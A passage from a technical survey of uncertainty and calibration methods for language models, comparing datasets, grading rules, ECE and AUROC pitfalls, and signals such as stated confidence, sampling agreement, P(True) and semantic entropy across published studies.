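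Other groups reward abstention itself. According to *EARS* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating models, Abstain-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to abstain and then ask for clarification. On SelfAware, *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only the refusal rate for unanswerable questions, so wrongful refusals again go unmeasured. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to write "I don't know" and tests it on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% are unanswerable, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

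Superficial learning also remains a concern. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a study of tax questions, cites recent work in which reinforcement learning taught models to abstain, but the skill carried over only weakly to new kinds of question. The study leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and uses a second model call to check the question for contradictions. If the check finds one, the system abstains, whatever the first call answered. The system abstained in 70% to 83% of the cases where it should have, and its accuracy on sound questions fell by at most 5.1 percentage points.

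## Which datasets and grading rules were used, and how much do they affect the results?

Every accuracy, ECE and AUROC figure depends on the questions asked and the rule for deciding which answers are right. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers mostly reused datasets that others had built to measure accuracy. Exceptions include CalibratedMath, built for research on confidence, and SelfAware, built for research on unanswerable questions.

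| Dataset | Size | Answer format | What it tests | Used in work on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | About 95,000 questions | Name or short phrase | General knowledge | Agreement, self-judgement, stated confidence, abstention |
| SciQ | About 14,000 questions | Short phrase or options | School science | Stated confidence |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions | Free text or options | Resistance to common misconceptions | Answer probabilities, stated confidence, abstention |
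| CoQA | About 127,000 questions | Short free text | Conversation about a passage | Agreement, abstention |
| Natural Questions | About 320,000 questions | Short phrase | Facts people search for online | Agreement, abstention |
| SQuAD | Over 100,000 questions | Phrase from a passage | Reading | Abstention |
| MMLU | 15,908 questions | One of four letters | Exam knowledge in 57 subjects | Answer probabilities, abstention |
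| BIG-bench | About 200 tasks | Varies, often options | A wide mix of abilities | Answer probabilities |
| GSM8K | About 8,500 problems, 1,319 of them for testing | Number after written reasoning | Grade-school mathematics | Agreement, self-judgement, stated confidence |
| LAMBADA | About 10,000 passages | One missing word | Understanding of a long passage | Self-judgement |
| HumanEval | 164 problems | Python function | Programming | Agreement, self-judgement |

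Tian and colleagues give TriviaQA's size as 650,000 question-answer pairs, but that figure counts each question once for every document that supports its answer. Most studies used only a sample.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

A program can check a letter or a final number without error, and it can test a Python function by running it. Free text is harder to grade, and researchers used three kinds of rule:

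- **Exact match** accepts an answer only if it is the same as a reference answer.
- **Word overlap** accepts an answer that shares enough words with the reference.
- **A judge model** reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is right.

The most common overlap measure is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Precision $P$ is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall $R$ is its length divided by the length of the reference. The score is usually their harmonic mean:

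$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. If the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is Paris", the reply has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so it scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. A correct answer of $L$ words scores $2/(L+1)$ against a one-word reference, so no correct answer longer than five words can pass. Wrong answers can also pass. If the reference is "George Washington", the answer "George Bush" scores 0.5.

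Such mistakes affect calibration and discrimination differently. Suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.8, four of them right, and five with confidence 0.4, two of them right. The table shows what happens if the grader rejects one correct answer because of its wording.

| Grading of the ten answers | Measured accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grades correct | 60% | 0 | 0.71 |
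| One right answer at confidence 0.8 marked wrong | 50% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| One right answer at confidence 0.4 marked wrong | 50% | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If a grader marks correct answers as wrong, a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident. AUROC falls if the model had high confidence in the rejected answer and rises if it had low confidence, so a grading mistake can make a confidence signal look better than it is.

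Tian and colleagues used judge models because exact match rejected too many good answers. They asked GPT-3.5 whether the model's answer and the reference meant the same thing. For TriviaQA they switched to GPT-4, because GPT-3.5's grades often differed from a human grader's. Grading rules can also differ between judges. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026), which still tests on Natural Questions, uses a prompt that requires the judge to reject answers that are only partially correct.

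### A bias shared by grader and confidence signal

Random grading mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for the effect of reversing each grade with probability $p$, regardless of the model's confidence. When half the answers are right, an AUROC of $A$ becomes

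$$A(1-2p) + p$$

With 10% of grades reversed, 0.80 becomes 0.74 and 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both methods look worse, but their order stays the same.

The ranking of confidence methods can change if the grader's mistakes are related to the confidence signal. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that answer length links the two. Longer answers have lower probabilities and tend to get lower ROUGE-L scores. A long correct answer can therefore get low confidence and be marked wrong, which makes the low confidence appear justified.

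One study tested eight ways of measuring uncertainty with seven graders, on four question-answering datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence, a style that overlap rules handle badly. People also compared 450 answers with their references, with four people judging each answer. Judge models agreed best with these human judgments, and most of the overlap rules used in earlier studies agreed poorly.

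The clearest evidence that grading rules affect the results came from using an answer's length as its uncertainty score. This score did about as well as established methods when graders measured word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when judge models graded the answers. The rankings of answer probability, length-normalised probability and trained probes also changed a great deal with the grader.

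These results cast some doubt on the AUROC figures that Kuhn and colleagues reported for semantic entropy, since both their grader and their entropy measure can depend on answer length. They got similar results with exact match and another overlap measure, but those graders also penalise long answers. However, Lin, Trivedi and Sun graded answers with GPT-3.5 and still found semantic entropy far better than a random ranking. The method's usefulness therefore does not depend on one grading rule, although the size of its lead over other methods may.

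Santilli and colleagues recommend using judge models, but advise checking their grades against human grades on each new task. They told their human graders to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so a judge's agreement with these graders does not reveal errors in the references. A judge could also share a bias with the confidence signal, especially if the same model supplies both.

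Ielanskyi and colleagues, who studied the problem at the same time, are more cautious about judges. A judge's verdict can change with the prompt, the model or a second sample from the same model. With a single judge, a method's measured AUROC could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many published differences between methods. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation.

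They also measured how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing a favourable grader. The table shows how often each of four of the 14 methods ranked in the top three.

| Method | Average over several judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |

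Even with averaged judges, answer length ranked in the top three more often than the 21% expected of an average method. Santilli and colleagues, by contrast, found that length came last under judge models. The grading may be at fault because judges still have some length bias, or longer answers to these questions may really be wrong more often.

### What ECE can hide

Even when every answer is graded correctly, ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.61 and are right 75% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.69 and are right 55% of the time. With ten bins of equal width, all the answers fall into the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the two halves fall into different bins and ECE is 0.14. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues,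 2019) describes this cancellation as one of several faults of ECE in image classification.

Using more bins can make ECE too high, because chance has more effect on a bin with few answers. For a perfectly calibrated model whose 1,000 confidence values all lie close to 80%, ten bins of 100 answers would give an ECE of about 3% instead of 0, because the measured accuracy in each bin would differ from the confidence by about 3 points on average. With 100 bins of ten answers, ECE would be about 10%. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that binned ECE can overestimate the true error and that the best number of bins depends on the sample size. It also finds that bins with equal numbers of answers are generally less biased than bins of equal width.

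Stated confidence is particularly hard to bin. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six recent models for a confidence between 0 and 100. For each model, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of the replies, so most bins of equal width are nearly empty. Two models gave 90 most often. With ten bins of equal width, 90 lies on the border between two of them, so placing it in the upper rather than the lower bin can move more than a third of the answers. Bins that hold equal numbers of answers don't fully solve this. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of its replies, and a program would have to spread these identical values over about seven of the ten bins.

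Large calibration errors are less sensitive to these choices. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of models in several languages, recomputed ECE with 5 to 25 bins. With ten or more bins, Llama 3's ECE in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%, and English was better calibrated at every bin count. An ECE of 40% is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a difference between 3% and 5% on 1,000 questions may come from the bins or from chance.

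ECE also depends on how accurate the model is. GPT-4 had a low ECE on GSM8K when it gave every answer 100% confidence, because nearly all its answers were right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, small models got almost every GSM8K, HumanEval and arithmetic problem wrong. When they judged their own answers, they gave nearly all of them a low probability of being true, so they too looked well calibrated and had low Brier scores.

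Ranking confidence signals by ECE can favour the less useful one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among sampled answers, which had an ECE of 7%. But stated confidence mostly stayed near the models' overall accuracy, and agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well, as measured by the discrimination term of the Brier score. Agreement also had the best Brier score in the comparison, 0.147, well below the 0.202 from always stating 28%.

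### The same name for different measures

Published ECE figures do not all use the same formula. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width and the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Its ECE covers only the model's top answer, while its calibration plots include every option. The paper also reports the square root of the mean squared gap, which it describes as better founded in theory.

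Tian and colleagues describe ECE as a squared error weighted by the share of answers in each bin, which can give a very different value from the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy. If the gap is 0.2 for half the answers and 0 for the rest, the average absolute gap is 0.10, the average squared gap is 0.02, and the square root of that is 0.14.

Their published figures, however, look like ordinary gaps rather than squared ones. For one method on TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.471 and a Brier score of 0.476 after temperature scaling. The Brier score includes the squared gap as its penalty for miscalibration. If that penalty were 0.471, only 0.005 would remain for everything else, so the model would have to separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly or have an accuracy close to 0% or 100%. Neither is plausible here. If 0.471 is an ordinary gap, its square is 0.222,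 and the remaining 0.254 is about what one would expect from a model with middling accuracy whose confidence barely separates right from wrong answers.

The definition of calibration error can also change which method has the lower error. Nixon and colleagues compared two versions of histogram binning, which replaces a confidence with the accuracy measured on other data for predictions of similar confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the ordinary version had an ECE of 0.7%, compared with 1.3% for a version fitted separately to each class. When they measured calibration error class by class, the ordinary version had the higher error, at 2.1% compared with 1.9%.

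The abbreviation "AUC" causes similar confusion. In Tian and colleagues' paper it means the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, not AUROC, and scores on the two measures should never be ranked together. A model that is right 90% of the time but assigns confidence at random scores higher on Tian's measure (about 0.90) than a model that is right 40% of the time and ranks its answers perfectly (0.77), though their AUROCs are 0.5 and 1. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 66.7% and an accuracy-based area of 39.3% for the same method, model and data.

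### What short factual questions leave out

Ielanskyi and colleagues list 14 studies of uncertainty in generated text, of which eleven used question answering as a test and ten used only that. The reference answers in the datasets they examined were usually only one or two words long. Kuhn and colleagues chose question answering because correctness is easier to establish for an answer than for a summary.

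This choice left out several common uses of language models. One grade cannot describe a long answer that mixes true and false claims. For a summary or a translation, people may disagree about what counts as correct. Other questions have many right answers, and a short list of reference answers will miss some of them. HumanEval largely avoids this problem because its tests can accept different programs.

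The task also limits which measures can be used. Kuhn and colleagues preferred AUROC to the Brier score for free text because it isn't possible to add up the probabilities of every wording of the right answer. As a result, much of the work on sampled answers shows how well a signal ranks short answers, but not whether the signal's values match the answers' accuracy.

Newer tests fill some of these gaps. Band and colleagues use biographies to test long answers, AbstentionBench covers questions that a model should decline, and LifeEval uses estimates whose true chance of being right is known. SimpleQA, a 2024 dataset that Santilli and colleagues used, still consists of questions about short facts, like the older TriviaQA.

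*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) extends calibration tests to proofs. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the relation was far from perfect. At the highest of five confidence levels, calibration error was under 1 percentage point for GPT-5.2 and 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The other models' errors were too large for their top ratings to serve as a safe threshold.

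Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using more tasks in programming, mathematics and writing under fixed constraints, because a program can check the answers without a reference answer or a judge. This removes the grading problem for those tasks, but not for summaries, advice or essays, where no program can decide whether the whole answer is right.

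## How do the methods relate, and which separates right from wrong answers best?

Several confidence signals describe the same thing, the distribution of answers a model gives to a question. Here $p(c \mid x)$ is again the total probability of all wordings of a meaning $c$. If a user samples $m$ answers $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the share that express $c$ is

$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[s_i \in c]$$

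This share estimates $p(c \mid x)$, so counting samples can measure answer probability when an answer has too many wordings to list or the provider hides the token probabilities. The estimate is rough. For a true probability of 0.7, ten samples give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/10}$, or about 0.14. Sampling at a temperature other than 1 also changes the distribution that the share estimates.

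Semantic entropy summarises the whole distribution over meanings in one number. Suppose the leading answer has a probability of 0.6. The entropy is 0.67 if one other answer has the remaining 0.4, and 1.23 if four other answers have 0.1 each. Entropy is a better signal than the leading answer's probability if the model is wrong more often when its other answers are scattered, but a worse one if the model is right 60% of the time in both cases.

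P(True) comes from a different distribution, the model's distribution over replies to a second prompt that asks whether an answer is true. Stated confidence is generated text, so a model may write "80%" in one reply and "95%" in the next. Neither P(True) nor stated confidence has to match $p(c \mid x)$. When a question has many right answers, such as naming a prime, P(True) can correctly be close to 1 for each. If only one answer can be right, the P(True) values of the different answers should add up to no more than 1, but the method doesn't ensure this.

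Selective prediction works with any of these signals, since it only compares a signal with a threshold.

### What each method needs

| Signal | Access to the model | Calls per question | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Token probabilities | 1 | No |
| Stated confidence, from a prompt | Text | 1 or 2 | No |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or text if sampled | 2, or more if sampled | No, but solved examples help |
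| Share of agreeing samples | Text | About 5 to 40 | No |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text if based on counts | About 10, plus an entailment model | No |
| Distance from the training data | Hidden states | 1 | No, but needs training texts |
| Trained probe or P(IK) | Hidden states, and weights for P(IK) | 1 | Yes |
| Stated confidence, after fine-tuning | Weights | 1 | Yes |

*LM-Polygraph* (2023) presents a Python library that offers many of these methods through one interface. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) extended it into a benchmark of eleven tasks in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. The tasks cover question answering, translation, summarisation, and checking individual claims in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. Vashurin and colleagues rate the computation needed as low for single-reply methods,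 medium for P(True) and high for sampling. They say that simple methods based on token probabilities often perform as well as those that need more computation.

Most methods in the table can rank answers without graded examples, but they need them to produce probabilities, because a score such as semantic entropy is not a probability of being right. Vashurin and colleagues convert such scores with a form of histogram binning. For example, if 55% of graded answers with an entropy between 0.8 and 1.0 were right, a new answer with an entropy of 0.9 gets a confidence of 55%. All answers in a bin get the same confidence, so this version loses the ranking within the bin.

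They also overstate a limit of sampling when they say it can't score individual claims in a long text because other samples may not mention them. SelfCheckGPT used sampling to score individual sentences, with better results than GPT-3's own token probabilities. Still, a true detail looks unsupported if the other samples happen to leave it out. Claim-conditioned probability, one of the methods in the benchmark, avoids this problem by using only the original text. It replaces single tokens with the model's next most likely choices and compares the meaning of the claim before and after.

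### Five samples or one better prompt?

Xiong and colleagues compared agreement between sampled answers with stated confidence on GPT-3.5. They measured agreement across five answers to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table compares this with the confidence GPT-3.5 stated in a single reply to the same prompt, and with the confidence it stated when asked for several guesses and a probability for each.

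| GPT-3.5, AUROC / ECE | Stated, reasoning prompt | Stated, several guesses | Agreement among five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.548 / 10.1% | 0.585 / 19.6% | 0.927 / 6.3% |
| Professional law | 0.522 / 39.7% | 0.589 / 16.7% | 0.656 / 26.0% |
| Dates | 0.574 / 23.4% | 0.742 / 26.1% | 0.668 / 17.0% |
| StrategyQA | 0.598 / 22.0% | 0.613 / 14.0% | 0.608 / 23.3% |
| Business ethics | 0.560 / 30.0% | 0.733 / 12.4% | 0.790 / 20.7% |
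| Average | 0.560 / 25.0% | 0.652 / 17.8% | 0.730 / 18.7% |

According to the paper, agreement among five sampled answers consistently beats stated confidence on both calibration and discrimination. The discrimination claim holds when both methods use the same prompt, since agreement had the higher AUROC on all five datasets. But compared with stated confidence from a prompt that asks for several guesses, agreement had a lower AUROC on dates and StrategyQA and a higher ECE on three datasets. Its average ECE was also slightly worse, and it needed five times as many calls.

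Most of agreement's lead in AUROC over the several-guesses prompt comes from GSM8K. Without this dataset, the averages are 0.681 for agreement and 0.669 for several guesses. The GSM8K comparison is also uneven. GPT-3.5 solved 80% of the problems with the reasoning prompt but only 23% when it had to list guesses, so the two methods had to detect different mistakes. The rise from 0.548 to 0.927 with the same prompt is better evidence that agreement works well on arithmetic.

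Xiong and colleagues tried two other ways to vary the answers. Paraphrasing the question gave an average AUROC of 0.692 and an ECE of 24.3%. Adding a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer should be" followed by a random answer, gave an average AUROC of 0.696 and an ECE of 17.3%. This method assumes that a model is less likely to change an answer when it is confident in it. Tentative hints worked better than confident ones or hints that cited a source, perhaps because a firm hint can make the model abandon a correct answer. Neither method had a higher average AUROC than repeating the prompt.

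### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Sampled replies can each include a stated confidence, so a user can combine the two signals. Xiong and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, with five replies that each listed several guesses. They compared the plain share of agreeing answers with two other rules. One weights each of the $M$ sampled answers $\hat Y_i$ by its stated confidence $C_i$, and gives answer $Y$ the confidence

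$$C(Y) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat Y_i = Y]\, C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i}$$

If three replies give one answer at 90% and two give another at 60%, the first answer gets 2.7/3.9, or 69%, instead of 60%.

The other rule, Pair-Rank, uses only the order of the guesses, not the stated numbers. It assumes that the model lists answer $u$ before answer $v$ with probability $P(u)/(P(u)+P(v))$, and finds the probabilities that best explain the observed orders. If one of two candidates comes first in four of five replies, the rule gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the same answer always comes first, the best fit is 1 and 0, so the rule can still assign too much confidence to a mistake that the model repeats.

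| GPT-4, five replies | Share of answers | Weighted by stated confidence | Pair-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, GSM8K | 0.844 | 0.410 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, professional law | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| AUROC, dates | 0.689 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| AUROC, sports | 0.603 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| AUROC, StrategyQA | 0.654 | 0.705 | 0.621 |
| AUROC, business ethics | 0.563 | 0.844 | 0.676 |
| Average AUROC | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.676 |
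| Average ECE | 12.0% | 11.5% | 6.9% |

On average, combining the signals barely changed discrimination. The weighted rule did beat the plain share on five of the six datasets, but on GSM8K it ranked answers worse than guessing would. Its large gain on business ethics comes from only about 100 questions. (The paper prints an average ECE of 14.8% for this rule, but its own six figures average 11.5%.)

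Pair-Rank clearly improved calibration. The paper reports that it can reduce ECE to as low as 0.028, but that result is for the sports questions alone. The average over all six datasets was 0.069, and ECE on law was 0.153.

A later test was more favourable to combining methods. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence, answer probability, agreement and a hybrid method, CoCoA, on four question-answering tasks. CoCoA, which combines an answer's probability with its similarity to other sampled answers, performed best overall on both calibration and discrimination. The study used a single open model, so the result may not hold for others.

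### What "the model's probabilities" meant in *Just Ask for Calibration*

Tian and colleagues found that the confidence chat models state is often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. However, they estimated those probabilities by counting answers across ten samples, so their baseline measured agreement between samples. They also estimated P(True) from samples. Their experiments therefore compare confidence stated in one reply with a count over ten replies, and they don't show how well the models' token probabilities would have done.

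The share of samples that give the most common answer can overstate that answer's probability. If a model gives two answers with a probability of 0.5 each, the more common one makes up 62% of ten samples on average, because chance usually favours one of them. More samples would reduce this error, but Tian and colleagues found that using 20 samples with GPT-3.5 did not meaningfully improve calibration. The small number of samples is therefore probably not the main reason for the overconfidence they measured.

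The sampling settings may matter more for the Claude models. Tian and colleagues kept the default, which samples only from the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of 0.7. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.7 would appear in every sample and receive a confidence of 1. This setting could account for some of the overconfidence they attribute to Claude's probabilities.

Their result still has practical value, because asking once for several guesses takes much less computation than drawing ten samples. Stated confidence did not always rank answers better, though. For Claude 1, the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage was lower with four stated guesses than with the count on all three datasets (0.814 against 0.915 on TriviaQA, for example). This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that agreement did better at discrimination but not at calibration. However,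 the area does not measure discrimination alone, because it also rises with accuracy and the two methods can choose different answers.

Xiong and colleagues compared GPT-3's stated confidence with the probability of the answer's own tokens. With the prompt for several guesses, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.54 over five datasets, and token probability had 0.62. With the reasoning prompt, the figures were 0.50 and 0.55. Xiong and colleagues call this gap narrow, but stated confidence was close to guessing and token probability was not much better, so the comparison is little evidence about stronger models.

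Calibration depended heavily on which tokens' probabilities were used to compute confidence. When Xiong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all tokens in a reply that included reasoning, ECE was almost equal to accuracy on four of the five datasets. This happened because the product of so many probabilities was close to 0 for every answer. On StrategyQA, ECE and accuracy were both 67.6%.

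### Eighty models, one reply each

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They asked each model for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge its wording if unsure. They took three signals from each reply: the geometric mean of its token probabilities, the stated number, and a rating of how confident the wording sounded. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated the wording after the researchers had removed the number.

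On average, the rating of the wording had the best AUROC and ECE, about 10% better than the next best signal. Results vary by model, as the table shows.

| AUROC on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | Token probabilities | Stated number | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 24.8% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 72.2% | 0.615 | 0.712 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
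| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6% | – | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, reasoning mode | 82.9% | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, reasoning mode | 88.0% | 0.761 | 0.778 | 0.762 |

Hedged wording has its largest advantage in weak models, but Tao and colleagues explain that this is misleading because small models often don't follow the instructions. The judge gives such replies low confidence, and many of them are wrong, so the signal detects malformed replies more than doubt. Among 18 models with accuracy above 75%, the stated number had the higher AUROC in ten and hedged wording in seven, with one tie.

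The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, may also have used its own knowledge. It answered 78.7% of the same questions correctly, so it could have recognised some mistakes, even though it was told to consider only how certain the reply sounded. The researchers checked how it interpreted hedging words on sentences such as a prediction that someone will buy a watch, where there were no mistakes to recognise. They also dropped 17% of replies on average because a program could not extract an answer or a confidence.

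According to the paper, post-training improved all three signals in the Qwen3 models, but its tables show that the ECE of token probabilities rose at all six sizes tested both before and after post-training. For the model with 4 billion parameters, it rose from 32.4% to 41.8%. The AUROC of token probabilities also rose at five of the six sizes. Anthropic's early test of RLHF had similarly found that it damaged calibration, though the probabilities still held useful information.

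### Which rankings hold across models and tasks

Tao and colleagues left sampling out of their main comparison because of the computation it requires, but an appendix includes it for the Qwen3 models. They sampled ten more answers and calculated the share that agreed with the original.

| Qwen3, AUROC | Token probabilities | Stated number | Hedged wording | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
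| 4 billion | 0.654 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 8 billion | 0.572 | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| 14 billion | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 32 billion | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

Agreement had a higher AUROC than token probabilities and stated numbers at every size, and a lower ECE than all three other signals. Its AUROC overtook that of hedged wording at 8 billion parameters. The paper calls the gain in AUROC relatively marginal, which is fair for the middle sizes but not for the largest model in the table. That model's ECE was 8.2% with agreement and 14.9% with the best other signal.

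The task can reverse this order. In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 12 methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 20 samples for methods that needed them. Stated confidence came from a second message after the answer.

| Task | Among the best at ranking answers | Among the worst |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, with options | Stated confidence | Average token probability |
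| TriviaQA | Agreement measured by entailment | Stated confidence, average token probability |
| GSM8K | Agreement measured by entailment, semantic entropy | Spread of the samples' hidden states |
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence, P(True) | Agreement measured by entailment, semantic entropy |
| German–English translation | P(True) | Average token probability |

The facts in SimpleQA are much more obscure than those in TriviaQA, and Xia and colleagues suggest that entailment-based methods fail when a model knows too little. If a model knows almost none of the answers, its sampled answers may disagree on nearly every question, so the level of agreement varies too little to rank the questions. The grading could also have favoured the best-scoring methods, because the same Llama model answered the questions, judged its own confidence and decided whether its answers matched the references.

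On the task of writing email subject lines, none of the 12 methods worked well, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.59. Tao and colleagues found that, within one test, AUROC was over 10% higher on average in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history.

The best-supported ranking is that agreement across replies separates right from wrong answers better than a number stated in a single reply to the same prompt. This held on all five of Xiong and colleagues' datasets with GPT-3.5 and at all seven sizes of Qwen3. Xia and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA and SimpleQA are exceptions, although their stated confidence came from a separate prompt. The rank of average token probability varies. It performed close to chance on several of Xia and colleagues' tasks, yet it had the highest AUROC of the three single-reply signals in five of the eight Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues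 ran in reasoning mode.
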